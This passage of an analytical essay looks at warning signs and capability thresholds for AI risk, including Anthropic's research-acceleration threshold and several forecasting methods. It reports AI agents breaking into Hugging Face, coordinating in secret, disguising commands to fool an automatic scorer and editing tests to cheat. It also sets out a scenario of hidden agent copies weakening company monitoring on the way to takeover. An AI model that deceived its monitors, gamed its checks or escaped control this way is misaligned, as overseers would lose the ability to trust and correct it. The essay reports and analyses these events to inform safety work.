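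The intrusion did not meet Yudkowsky's definition of a fire alarm. OpenAI's announcement made the break-in common knowledge, but people still disagreed about what it meant. In Infosecurity Magazine, Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep blamed the humans who had decided it was "safe to keep running after the warning signs started flashing", while Julie Nicholson of Advania UK, a technology services company, was more troubled by how human the agents' behaviour had become. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes the term "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who used it for accidents that complicated, tightly connected systems will eventually produce. On that reading, the intrusion reveals more about how companies build systems than about AI in particular.

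Even people who considered it a serious warning had no agreed response comparable to leaving the building when a fire alarm sounds. Some wanted better isolation, some more monitoring and some slower development. Grace had anticipated this problem, noting that an alarm that makes it acceptable to "go and take a look" does little to help someone who thinks it is time to jump out of the window.

The intrusion fits Grace's account of gradual concern better. It gave worried people a documented event to cite, and it probably made a costly pause easier for OpenAI to explain to investors and staff. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that a two-week pause in part of one company's training is a small response to such a strong sign. But he had argued that people would stay roughly as uncertain as before until very near the end, and in 2026 some of the most influential people in the industry changed what they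 were willing to say in public.

### A list of alarms from 2021

In 2021 Peter McCluskey, a writer on AI, published a list of events that might serve as a fire alarm, with a probability for each. His standard was demanding, since an alarm had to make 90% of AI researchers sound more worried than Brian Christian, who wrote a well-known book on AI alignment. The scenarios can overlap, and McCluskey said the probabilities were guesses he did not plan to defend. The table compares some of the scenarios with what happened.

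| Scenario | Chance of a real alarm | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading researchers increasingly agree that AI is dangerous and close | 15% | Partly happened. Many signed the 2023 statement, and others still disagree |
| Investors put billions of dollars into brand-new AI companies | 20% | Happened. Thinking Machines Lab raised about $2 billion in 2025, the year it started |
| Single companies spend around $100 billion a year on computing power | 20% | Roughly happened. Amazon's capital spending passed $100 billion in 2025, much of it on data centres |
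| AI assistants or employees misbehave spectacularly | 30% | Happened at Hugging Face |
| AI passes a rigorous Turing test but is harmless, and people relax | 5% | Partly happened. GPT-4.5 passed an easier version |

Several of these events have happened, but none seems to have had the effect McCluskey required. Investment on this scale would have astonished most people in 2021, but it grew through a series of smaller records, and many observers took it as a sign of a financial bubble. McCluskey had allowed for that reading by assigning a further 15% probability to a false alarm from investors.

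He was more accurate about misbehaving AI. Besides the 30% chance that it would cause a real alarm, he gave another 30% chance that several incidents would get a lot of publicity without causing a clear alarm, which fairly describes 2026 so far. He also expected AI employees to cause a few spectacular problems, but too soon before human-level AI to give much warning. If he is right about that, the incidents most likely to persuade people will also leave the least time to prepare.

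Another of his scenarios, which he gave a 15% probability, describes the period as a whole quite well. In it, AI surpasses people in one field after another at a pace that is hard to measure, causing "massive confusion about whether to be alarmed".

### Cotra's reading of the incident

Cotra, one of the METR staff who investigated the intrusion, wrote in August that it was far more severe than she had expected, even though she was an expert who already knew the public facts. Reports had said that agents were leaving notes for each other. Cotra assumed that this was a garbled description of the summaries that agents routinely write to save space, or that agents occasionally came across each other's files. She found that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Like her, OpenAI's own staff may have seen warning signs and assumed an innocent explanation.

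Other findings worried her more than the number of messages. Some agents put their own tasks at risk to test ideas for the group, and other agents pressed them to. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents tried to disguise commands by appearing to run one while running another. They were trying to fool an automatic scorer, but the same methods could mislead a person reading the logs.

Cotra compared the incident with the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier, in which single agents edited tests or looked up answers. By that comparison, she wrote, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She later explained that another jump of the same size might lead agents to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company, which she thought the best agents would probably be capable of within six months. The hidden group could then recruit newer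 models and weaken the company's monitoring. As the company handed over more of its work to AI, the group might come to control the company and eventually threaten governments that depended on its systems. Cotra did not predict a takeover within six months, although some readers understood her that way.

The 50% figure is an impression, not a measurement. It depends on a comparison between two points in time, and the second stands out because it was so extreme. One sharp jump doesn't establish a trend in behaviour or in test scores. The agents' conduct also depended heavily on their circumstances. OpenAI found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the same test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran them with the software and instructions of its public ChatGPT product. Some agents that found the message board refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer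 of private data.

This evidence is less reassuring about what happens inside a company, where Cotra expects the danger to begin and where OpenAI had been running the agents without those protections. Her strongest argument is that the behaviour of the agents in July could be the last warning this clear. They made little effort to hide from people, but she thinks they could easily have made more if they had been trying to fool human investigators instead of a scorer. Future agents may do so, and companies may fix the visible symptoms without removing the cause. If nobody has reported a hidden group of agents by the end of February 2027, six months after her post, that will be only weak evidence that none exists, because the forecast is about agents that are good at hiding.

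## Why danger thresholds are hard to set in advance

People hesitate over ambiguous signs partly because they have to decide on the spot, in front of colleagues who look calm. A capability threshold lets people make the decision earlier, under less pressure. But nobody can measure danger directly, so whoever writes the threshold has to link a test score to a harm that has never happened.

### From a feared harm to a promised response

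A complete threshold has five parts: the feared harm, the ability a model would need to cause it, a test that stands in for that ability, the score that counts as reaching it, and the response the company promises. One example is the weapons threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary safety framework. The feared harm is a catastrophe caused with a known type of chemical or biological weapon. To cause it, a model would need to be able to "significantly help" people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such a weapon and use it.

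A company may set its threshold for the wrong ability. Someone with excellent written advice may still lack the skill to carry it out in a laboratory, so a model could cross the threshold without adding much danger. It would be worse if the harm came from an ability that nobody had listed. A month after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic published a risk report that did not count hacking among its core threats. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds this odd, though he understands the argument that hacking alone may not be catastrophic enough to qualify.

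The test and the score are even harder to choose. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic asked small groups of people to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, and people who could also use the model scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had estimated that a gain of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that a gain of five times or more would add significant risk, so the model passed. But each group had only about ten people, and each average had a margin of error of 13 percentage points. Within those margins, the true gain could have been anywhere from 1.3 times (50% against 38%) to 6.3 times (76% against 12%). The result was therefore too imprecise to show whether the model was acceptable or dangerous, even assuming that a written plan is a good measure of someone's ability to acquire a weapon,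 which is also uncertain.

After this and other tests, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and it applied the promised safeguards without waiting to find out. This was a sensible way to handle a borderline score, but it left open whether the model was dangerous enough to need those safeguards, which the threshold was meant to determine.

The response to a threshold can fail even when a company has named the harm, tested for the ability and promised the right kind of protection, as Anthropic had for this threshold. Its safeguards include classifiers, which are filters that try to detect and block requests for help with such weapons. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written for security professionals, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier.

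### Setting the alarm below the danger

A company learns that a model has reached a threshold only when it next tests the model, and then needs time to build the safeguards. An early warning threshold allows for both delays, because a model should cross it some time before becoming dangerous.

Google DeepMind's safety framework names "critical capability levels", at which a model could do severe harm without extra safeguards, and sets a lower score, the *alert threshold*, that should give notice before a model reaches them. In spring 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for assisting cyberattacks. Google said a later version might reach the critical level within a few months, so it began testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. In November 2025 it judged that its next flagship, Gemini 3 Pro, was still below the critical level. The alert was still useful because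 Google used the extra months to prepare, but people could easily remember it as a false alarm.

How far below the danger to set the alert depends on how fast ability is growing:

margin = speed of progress × (time between tests + time to build safeguards)

Suppose a model's score on a hacking test rises by 2 points a month, the company tests every three months, and the safeguards take four months to build. In the worst case, the model crosses the alert threshold the day after a test, and seven months pass before the safeguards are ready. The alert threshold therefore has to be at least 14 points below the dangerous level. If progress doubles to 4 points a month, the margin has to be 28 points. If the company keeps the old margin, the model reaches the dangerous level three and a half months after crossing the alert threshold, and up to three of those months may pass before the next test.

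In its first framework, in 2024, Google partly allowed for this by aiming to repeat its tests whenever effective compute had grown sixfold. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, multiplied by improvements in how efficiently developers use it. If it grows faster, the tests automatically come closer together. But safeguards don't automatically become faster to build, so more frequent tests solve only part of the problem.

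METR estimates that Anthropic's pace of improvement has roughly doubled since October 2025. If so, any margin that Anthropic set before then as a level of ability now gives it about half as much time. Anthropic notes that faster AI research could also make all the other threats on its list develop very quickly. This makes it hard to set a threshold for research acceleration, because by the time a company is confident that progress has sped up, it has already lost some of the margin on its other thresholds.

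The obvious remedy is a wider margin, but that usually produces more false alarms. A false alarm here means paying for safeguards before anyone needs them.

### No first dangerous model

Some thresholds would be hard to place even with perfect tests, because they use terms with no exact boundary, such as "significantly help". A model that corrects one spelling mistake in a recipe for nerve gas does not significantly help anyone, while a model that guides a novice through every step does. Many models fall between these two, each slightly more helpful than the last, and it is hard to believe that any one small improvement makes the help significant.

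Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, from the Greek word for a heap, and usually credit it to Eubulides, who lived in the fourth century BC. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding one grain to something that is not a heap does not make it a heap. Both premises sound right, but applying the second one grain at a time leads to the plainly false conclusion that a million grains are not a heap.

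Philosophers disagree about which step goes wrong. Timothy Williamson holds that there is an exact number of grains at which a heap begins, but that nobody can know it. Others, such as Kit Fine, think our use of the word leaves the boundary open, so it could reasonably go in any of several places. On either view, a company setting a danger threshold has to choose where to draw the line, because no amount of testing will identify the first dangerous model, whether that is because the boundary is unknowable or because there isn't an exact one.

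The paradox becomes dangerous in practice when a company compares each new model with the previous one, finds only a small difference, and concludes that what was safe for the old model is safe for the new one. Each decision can be reasonable, and the company can still end up with a model it would never have released in one step. The engineers who accepted a little more O-ring damage after each shuttle flight went wrong in much the same way. A fixed threshold prevents this because staff compare each model with the threshold instead of with its predecessor.

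A sharp line can be useful even if its exact place is arbitrary. Driving at 51 kilometres an hour is barely more dangerous than driving at 50, but a limit of 50 gives drivers and police something they can check, so they don't have to argue about what counts as too fast on each stretch of road. The limit only has to fall within the range where reasonable people would disagree. It makes sense to choose the cautious end of that range if a missed danger would do much more harm than an unnecessary safeguard.

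Some limits are also easier to agree on than others. Thomas Schelling observed that countries at war found it easier to agree on "no gas" than on "some gas", because whatever amount they allowed, someone could ask why not slightly more. This may be why people who write thresholds for AI prefer round numbers such as "double" to a factor like 1.9, which would be just as defensible but much harder to agree on.

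Sharp thresholds, unlike vague ones, give people whose results fall near them a strong reason to argue about small differences and choose the measurement that suits them when a great deal depends on the outcome. In 2026, Anthropic ended up almost exactly at one of its own thresholds.

### Anthropic's threshold for research acceleration

Anthropic has had a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research since at least October 2024, when it reorganised its policy around capability thresholds. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* describes these as abilities that would require stronger safeguards than the existing ones. A model would cross the research threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, or if it could cause a "dramatic acceleration" in the growth of effective compute. Anthropic defined "dramatic" as two years of progress in one, at the average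 rate for 2018 to 2024. It put that average at about 35-fold a year, so a dramatic year would bring growth of 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold.

In March 2025 Anthropic split these into separate thresholds, with stronger security for the acceleration one. That version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the whole policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards were in place.

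Some readers doubted that Anthropic's safety policy was much of a commitment. One commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* pointed out that the original version already let the company "retroactively declare red lines green" by deciding, after a model failed a test, that the test had been too cautious. The commenter thought the 2024 version was worse because the decision now depended on the personal judgement of Anthropic's leaders instead of tests specified beforehand.

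In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automated R&D. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees because models had saturated most of its tests of research ability, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR found the published evidence inadequate and agreed that the risk was very low only because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a whole field of research.

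Anthropic rewrote the policy that same month and revised it four more times by July. The biggest change was that Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one careful company stopped while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research. This argument is reasonable up to a point, but the change also removes the part of the old policy that would have been hardest to honour.

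The version of 8 July 2026 contains the wording that people argued about in November. Anthropic will consider the research threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers for no more than five times the cost. It will also consider the threshold met if progress accelerates dramatically, for which it gives these conditions:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress in overall AI ability at double the earlier rate. The earlier rate means both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
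- It must be plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to causes such as more staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration must seem likely.

A footnote explains what doubling means. If training compute and efficiency each normally triple in a year, effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress fits two such years into one, so effective compute grows 81-fold (9 × 9). If AI speeds up only the research, training compute still triples, so efficiency has to improve 27-fold (81 / 3), which is three years of normal efficiency gains in one. Cotra similarly estimates that efficiency would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as normal.

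The baseline matters as much as the factor of two. If growth is normally ninefold a year, two years of progress in one means 81-fold growth. Against the old definition's average of 35-fold a year, the same growth would be only about 1.2 years of progress in one, which is far from dramatic. The ninefold figure is just an illustration, and the two policies aren't directly comparable because the old definition concerned the world's most capable model. But people who remember only that the threshold is "a doubling" could easily have different amounts of progress in mind.

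Five weeks after this version took effect, Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the version of the report it shared privately with METR, Anthropic did not rule out a higher figure. According to Brinsa, though, it thought its central estimate, just below two, was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

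The remaining events happened quickly, as Anthropic prepared to sell its shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared three successive versions of the company's prospectus, the document that describes its business and risks to investors. The table lists these versions with the other statements from those weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Position |
|---|---|---|
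| 26 October | Anthropic's prospectus | It "may not identify" a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and has in the past recognised an acceleration only afterwards |
| 5 November | METR | The models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the threshold already |
| 6 November | Cotra | Anthropic appears to have crossed it |
| 9 November | Anthropic's technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
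| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic has met it |

Anthropic based its final decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and said it had not relied on what it had observed from current models. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The only place to learn that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for self-accelerating research was the third version of a paragraph in a financial document.

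On 2 November, Anthropic admitted to investors that it had previously failed to notice an acceleration until it had crossed a threshold or was well under way, even though the company had better data than anyone outside and staff whose job was to watch for one. Zinner attributes this partly to what Anthropic was measuring. A test score for a finished model reflects research done months earlier, so it helps that the threshold also counts expected progress.

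### Disagreements over facts and over wording

Anthropic, METR and Cotra disagree less than the table suggests. One way to check is to suppose that they all accept the same measurement, for example that progress in July was 1.97 times as fast as before, and see who would still object.

Anthropic and METR would still disagree about wording. The estimate was just under two, so "not yet by a factor of 2" was literally correct. But the uncertainty in such an estimate is far larger than the 0.03 separating it from two, so the same data could hardly have ruled out a figure of 2.1. Somebody who read only the public sentence would have thought the estimate was comfortably below two.

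The dispute over whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July is also partly about wording. METR called it "plausible" that it had, yet Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. Both statements could be true if the researchers thought there was, for example, a 35% chance. The policy doesn't specify how likely a crossing must be before Anthropic has to act. At 35%, the company would have had to act if the policy required it to do so unless it was confident that it was below the threshold, which is the standard it applied to Opus 4 in 2025, but not if a crossing had to be more likely than not.

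The statements of 9 and 10 November conflict even less, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's pace. Zinner is right that both can be true.

The right baseline depends both on how the policy is worded and on the facts about earlier progress. METR compared the recent pace with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. The policy requires a comparison with the fastest extended progress that Anthropic has seen without much help from AI. In August the company was fairly confident that its speed-up in 2025 had come mainly from causes other than AI help. If that faster stretch lasted long enough to count as the baseline, a doubling would require faster progress than METR measured. METR's finding was also about well-specified tasks, whereas the policy refers to AI's overall abilities, for which nobody has a good measure.

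Other disagreements are about facts, so better definitions would not resolve them. People still don't know how much of the acceleration AI caused, although the policy requires only that a substantial share be plausible, and METR's estimate of 80% easily meets that requirement. The most important unknown is what Anthropic expected, and when. Under the July wording, expecting a doubling is enough to meet the threshold. If Anthropic's forecasts in July showed progress doubling by the autumn, it had met its own threshold four months before it said so. If the forecasts changed only in the autumn, it was reasonably prompt. METR could not describe the forecasts it saw, and the prospectus does not specify which models the company has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them.

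A threshold based on expected progress can give real warning, but for now only the company can tell when it has been crossed. If the threshold were based on observed progress, outsiders could check some of the observations, but the warning would come too late. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence, which would help outsiders check the facts. Anthropic could also make the wording more precise by stating in its policy how probable a crossing must be before it acts, and by naming the baseline period and its rate of progress.

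### What Anthropic has to do now

Anthropic has met the threshold and plans to record all critical activity in its AI development, then use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. It also plans to do ambitious security research, test its models' behaviour more systematically, and attack its own safeguards more effectively than the outsiders it pays to do so. At least one independent expert is to review its reports on this work.

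These measures are substantial, but none is a pause. In tripwire terms, the threshold has no fixed response that would stop anything. Anthropic wrote on 10 November that it was still "evaluating the implications" of having crossed the threshold.

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but an early warning threshold should be crossed while the risk is still low, so that there is time to prepare. The crossing therefore looks harmless, and a company that sees nothing bad happen will be tempted to conclude that the threshold was set in the wrong place. Mowshowitz expects AI companies to move their thresholds in this situation, and argues that they should honour the original ones.

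### Promises made before they cost anything

Holden Karnofsky made the best-known case for thresholds in 2024, in an essay on what he called if-then commitments. If a model can do some specified dangerous thing, then the developer must have specified protections in place, and must delay the model if it doesn't. (Karnofsky later joined Anthropic. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a summary of the February rewrite, describes the company's original approach in the same terms.)

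Setting danger thresholds in advance is attractive because people don't have to agree about the future. Someone who thinks AI will never help a novice build a weapon can accept a rule for what to do if it does, because they expect never to have to follow it. Someone who expects it next year gets the protections they want. Agreement is much harder once a company has a finished model, a release date and competitors about to overtake it. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was preparing for what might be the largest share sale ever when METR published its findings. Few executives would want to start discussing what level of acceleration is dangerous at such a time.

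Published commitments also let outsiders judge a company against its own stated standards. Cotra compared Anthropic's July wording with METR's public report and concluded that the threshold had been crossed four days before Anthropic announced it. Without that wording, she could only have written that progress seemed alarmingly fast. Commitments can also push a company's own staff to act. Anthropic says one past success of its policy was forcing staff to finish safeguards in time.

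Karnofsky accepted that the tests were immature, that companies would have to revise early versions of these commitments as they learned, and that voluntary promises would not be enough by themselves. But he argued that waiting for a mature science of testing could mean having no commitments when they were first needed. Anthropic did have to revise its threshold, as he expected. The danger is that letting a company improve its definition of a threshold can also let it weaken the promise attached to it, and Anthropic did both in less than two years.

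One reason not to rely on tripwires is that the available indicators are poor. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed methods for predicting when AI will match humans at most work. As an experiment, language models wrote most of the review's first draft, and RAND researchers directed and checked it. The review found that leading tests often saturate within two years of release, and that people in the same organisation reach very different conclusions from the same data. The researchers would rather compare many imperfect signals than wait for one definitive measure, and they want plans flexible enough to cope with developments that nobody foresaw.

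A tripwire is a bad fit for that kind of evidence. It attaches a fixed response to one reading, so a wrong reading leads to a wrong response. A false alarm might halt useful work for months and make people less willing to act on the next alarm. A missed alarm may be worse, since people who trust the tripwire could stop looking for other signs. The right response may also depend on facts that nobody knew when they wrote the rule, such as whether competitors have the same ability or whether a new safeguard has made that ability less dangerous.

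Sarma and colleagues still recommend explicit triggers tied to things people can observe, such as AI systems completing multi-week software projects by themselves, or AI substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. These triggers are for reassessment. Crossing one means that planners' assumptions are out of date, and the planners then decide what to do.

This avoids some of the harm of a mistaken tripwire, but defining one is just as difficult. For example, it isn't clear what the 50% trigger is half of. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that by August Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its main software. The trigger had therefore been reached if it is measured by code, but it may not have been if it is measured by the hours of work that people no longer have to do, or by the decisions that AI makes about which experiments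 to run.

Each side therefore accepts most of the other's case. Supporters of thresholds accept that the first ones will be set in the wrong places and that tests will mislead. Critics accept that without some concrete signal agreed in advance, planners will adjust to each new development and never reconsider. The two sides still disagree about how much to trust the people who will be in charge when the signal comes. If money, competition or gradual habituation is likely to make their judgement worse than it is now, it makes sense to fix the response in advance. Leaving the decision open makes more sense if they are likely to know much more by then and to be free to use that knowledge.

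Whether crossing a threshold should trigger a response automatically can depend on the response. A short pause is easy to reverse, so a false alarm does limited damage and a company can reasonably make the pause automatic, as OpenAI did for its most severe monitoring alerts. Abandoning a year's research programme because one index reached 2.0 rather than 1.97 would be much harder to defend. For decisions of that size, a trigger for reassessment is probably better, provided that the company also commits to a deadline for finishing the reassessment and to what it will do in the meantime. Without those commitments, it could keep reassessing while it trains the next model.

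## What can be monitored instead of a single threshold

A company that promises to reassess its plans when one index doubles will do so at the wrong time if that index is inaccurate. It is safer to watch several kinds of evidence that are unlikely to fail for the same reason. Researchers have proposed sets of indicators, as well as forecasts with specific dates. AI companies have begun to disclose incidents, and to search their old records when they learn of a new kind of failure.

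### Milestones that underlie many others

Coal miners used to take canaries underground because bad air affected the birds before it affected people. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a way to find similar early signs for AI. The organisers choose an event that worries them, ask experts which limitations of AI still prevent it, and treat each limitation as a milestone. The questions should match each expert's knowledge, so a machine-learning researcher describes the limits of methods they use every day, and a psychologist describes human abilities that machines lack.

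The experts then draw a map of the milestones, with an arrow from A to B if progress on A would allow progress on B. A milestone with many outgoing arrows is a canary, because reaching it should allow progress on many others. A bottleneck, which is a milestone that offers the only route to something important, is also a canary.

To illustrate the method, Cremer and Whittlestone used interviews with 25 experts about what kept machine learning from matching an average adult at the mental skills that paid work requires. They drew the map without a panel and call it "far from definitive". They identified three canaries from it, which are marked in the table below alongside some of the other milestones. The last column is a judgement made with hindsight.

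| Milestone named by 2021 | Meaning | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Variable binding and disentanglement (canary) | Forming abstract, separable representations that can be reused | Probably passed, but with no agreed test or date |
| Flexible memory (canary) | Storing knowledge and reusing it in new tasks | Partly passed, since agents keep and reuse notes |
| Positing unobservables (canary) | Reasoning about things that cannot be seen, such as intentions | Probably passed, but with no agreed date |
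| Grammar | Building and taking apart correct sentences | Passed |
| Visual question answering | Answering open-ended questions about an image | Passed |
| Mathematical reasoning | Developing and searching for proofs | Passed |
| Continual learning | Learning continuously as new data arrive | Not clearly passed |

On the map, the first canary, variable binding, supports both grammar and mathematical reasoning. GPT-3 was already writing grammatical English in 2020, before the paper came out. If the map is right, models by then had some of the ability that mathematics requires, and anyone who trusted the map had about five years' notice before AI reached gold level at the mathematical olympiad. But nobody announced that a model had learned variable binding, because there was no agreed test for it. People could only infer it from the abilities it was supposed to predict, so it didn't work as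 a warning.

Cremer and Whittlestone expected flexible memory to help AI act in settings where rewards come long after the actions that earn them, and to let AI learn continually. Agents now use notes in tasks that last many hours, which fits the first expectation. But the models behind them mostly stay fixed between training runs, so long tasks turned out not to need continual learning, at least in the form the experts had in mind.

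The method probably works better for narrower events, such as the manipulation of voters, which is their other illustration. They suggest interviewing people who run online influence campaigns, who know what limits those campaigns. One plausible answer in 2021 was that people stop talking to a bot once they recognise it as one. Anyone can test whether that is still true, and by 2025 judges in a Turing test were picking GPT-4.5 as the human over a real person.

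Even a correct map shows only the order of milestones, not when they will be reached. Cremer and Whittlestone accept that reaching a canary could lead to very rapid progress on whatever depends on it, leaving little time to prepare. They also point out that a good list of bottlenecks can serve as a research plan for people who want to remove them. They still prefer watching too many canaries to too few, because a false alarm takes up only some attention. Nobody appears to have run the full method with a panel and then checked its predictions, so there is little evidence for it.

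### Robust signals and relevant ones

The AGI forecasting review by Sarma and colleagues has two tables of things to watch. The first rates six signals by how consistent and independent they are. Trends in computing power, capital investment and the shift of expert forecasts towards earlier dates rate high. The continuation of scaling laws, which are regular relationships between a model's performance and the computing power and data used to train it, rates medium. Predictions of a particular year and forecasts of economic effects rate low. The second table lists five areas to follow: novel reasoning, automation of AI research, economic usefulness, spending on computing power, and abilities that matter for national security, such as hacking.

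The most robust signals are the least specific about danger. Computing power is fairly easy to count, but METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration, so someone who watched only compute would have missed it. The share of research that AI does is far more relevant, and Sarma and colleagues call it the leading indicator for sudden gains. However, only the companies can measure it well.

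Entries in such tables also go out of date quickly. The second table, which describes early 2026, puts models "well below expert level" on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-2, but another chapter of the same review reports a score of about 85% for a Google system that February. The table also says models have limited ability to carry out complex operations by themselves in areas such as cybersecurity. That was already doubtful, because in January an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into real outside systems during a test (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic did not discover this until August, so the reviewers couldn't have taken it into account.

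A different kind of indicator tracks whether people could still respond to a danger. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists 15 pathways by which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, and maps which of them cause or worsen others. Eight may lead directly to a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett rates six pathways as difficult to reverse and another five as almost impossible, including the release of such a model and continued improvement in training methods.

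Under the canary rule, the pathways to watch on Barnett's map are losing track of existing AI chips and losing track of new ones. Each affects six others, more than any other pathway does. Governments could count chips before anyone agrees on how capable a model is. But the map reflects one author's judgement and assumes that governments would restrain AI by limiting the computing power used in training. Barnett also thinks it may be impossible to know when the point of no return has come, and so recommends acting early.

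### Forecasts with a date and a meaning

Indicators show people where to look, but not how much to change their minds when one of them shifts. People can decide this in advance with a dated forecast, which records the probability that an event will happen by a certain date, and how worried the forecaster would be if it did and if it didn't.

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, looked for events worth forecasting in this way. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other questions. They first asked each person for the probability that AI would cause human extinction (defined as a population below 5,000) by 2100, and then which plausible earlier events would change that answer most.

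An event is informative if people expect to learn a lot from finding out whether it happens. Suppose a forecaster gives a catastrophe a 10% chance. A shocking event would raise this to 50%, but has only a 1% chance of happening. A milder event would raise it to only 20%, but has a 30% chance. If the milder event doesn't happen, the estimate should fall to about 5.7%, so that the two possibilities still average 10% (0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 5.7%). Finding out whether the milder event happens should move the estimate by six percentage points on average, compared with only 0.8 for the shocking one. The institute's measure uses the same principle.

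The interviews produced 75 questions, which eight superforecasters then rated. The researchers compared 13 of the questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the popular ones. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

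The absolute scores, however, are low. On a scale where 100% would mean that the answer settled the matter, the best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and governments responding ineffectively, scored 6.3%. The best popular question scored 0.28%. Even the answer to a well-chosen question would change most forecasters' estimates only slightly.

Defining events precisely is difficult too. One question is whether, by 2050, developers will have to try to disable or destroy an AI system after it seeks power, for example by hacking or infiltrating key systems, with costs above $5 million. The Hugging Face intrusion involved hacking, but OpenAI's agents were mostly trying to cheat on a test, and the company soon brought back a restricted version of its most capable models. People could argue for a long time about whether this counts, even though the question was carefully worded to be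 objective.

All these scores also depend on how much people expect to change their minds. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that later research could check whether people change their minds as much as they expected, once the first answers arrive in 2030. There were only eight raters, and many of their forecasts were quick guesses about remote possibilities. In August 2024 the forecasting site Metaculus opened the extinction question and four of the more informative near-term ones to the public (*Conditional Trees*, 2024).

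A related study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The concerned group, all experts in the field, gave an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 a 20% chance, while the sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, gave it 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find questions that could be answered by 2030 and would bring their views closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of 20.

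This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that one clear result will end the argument. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity in that time, and the concerned group gave 40%. Much of their dispute therefore seems to be about how soon such harm would come, and evidence from before 2030 may not change a sceptic's mind about that.

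Anyone can score a forecast once its date has passed. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 30% forecast scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't, and lower is better. A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because sensible forecasters often give 30% to things that happen. Judging skill takes dozens of forecasts, which favours questions about the next few months because they can be scored sooner.

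Forecasts about AGI itself have no track record, because none has come due. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about the arrival of advanced AI, in which experts' predictions looked no different from non-experts'. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) suggests scoring people on how well they predict other forecasters' judgements when the real answer is decades away. That rewards people for understanding the arguments, but they can all score well even if the whole group shares a mistake.

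### Learning from near misses

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance and descended too early. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

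The US air safety regulator, the FAA, set up a national reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA has run the scheme since 1976. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends in a report, and NASA's analysts may phone with questions. They then remove anything that could identify the person, add the report to a public database, and send out an alert if the danger looks urgent. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. Accidents and crimes are excluded. NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

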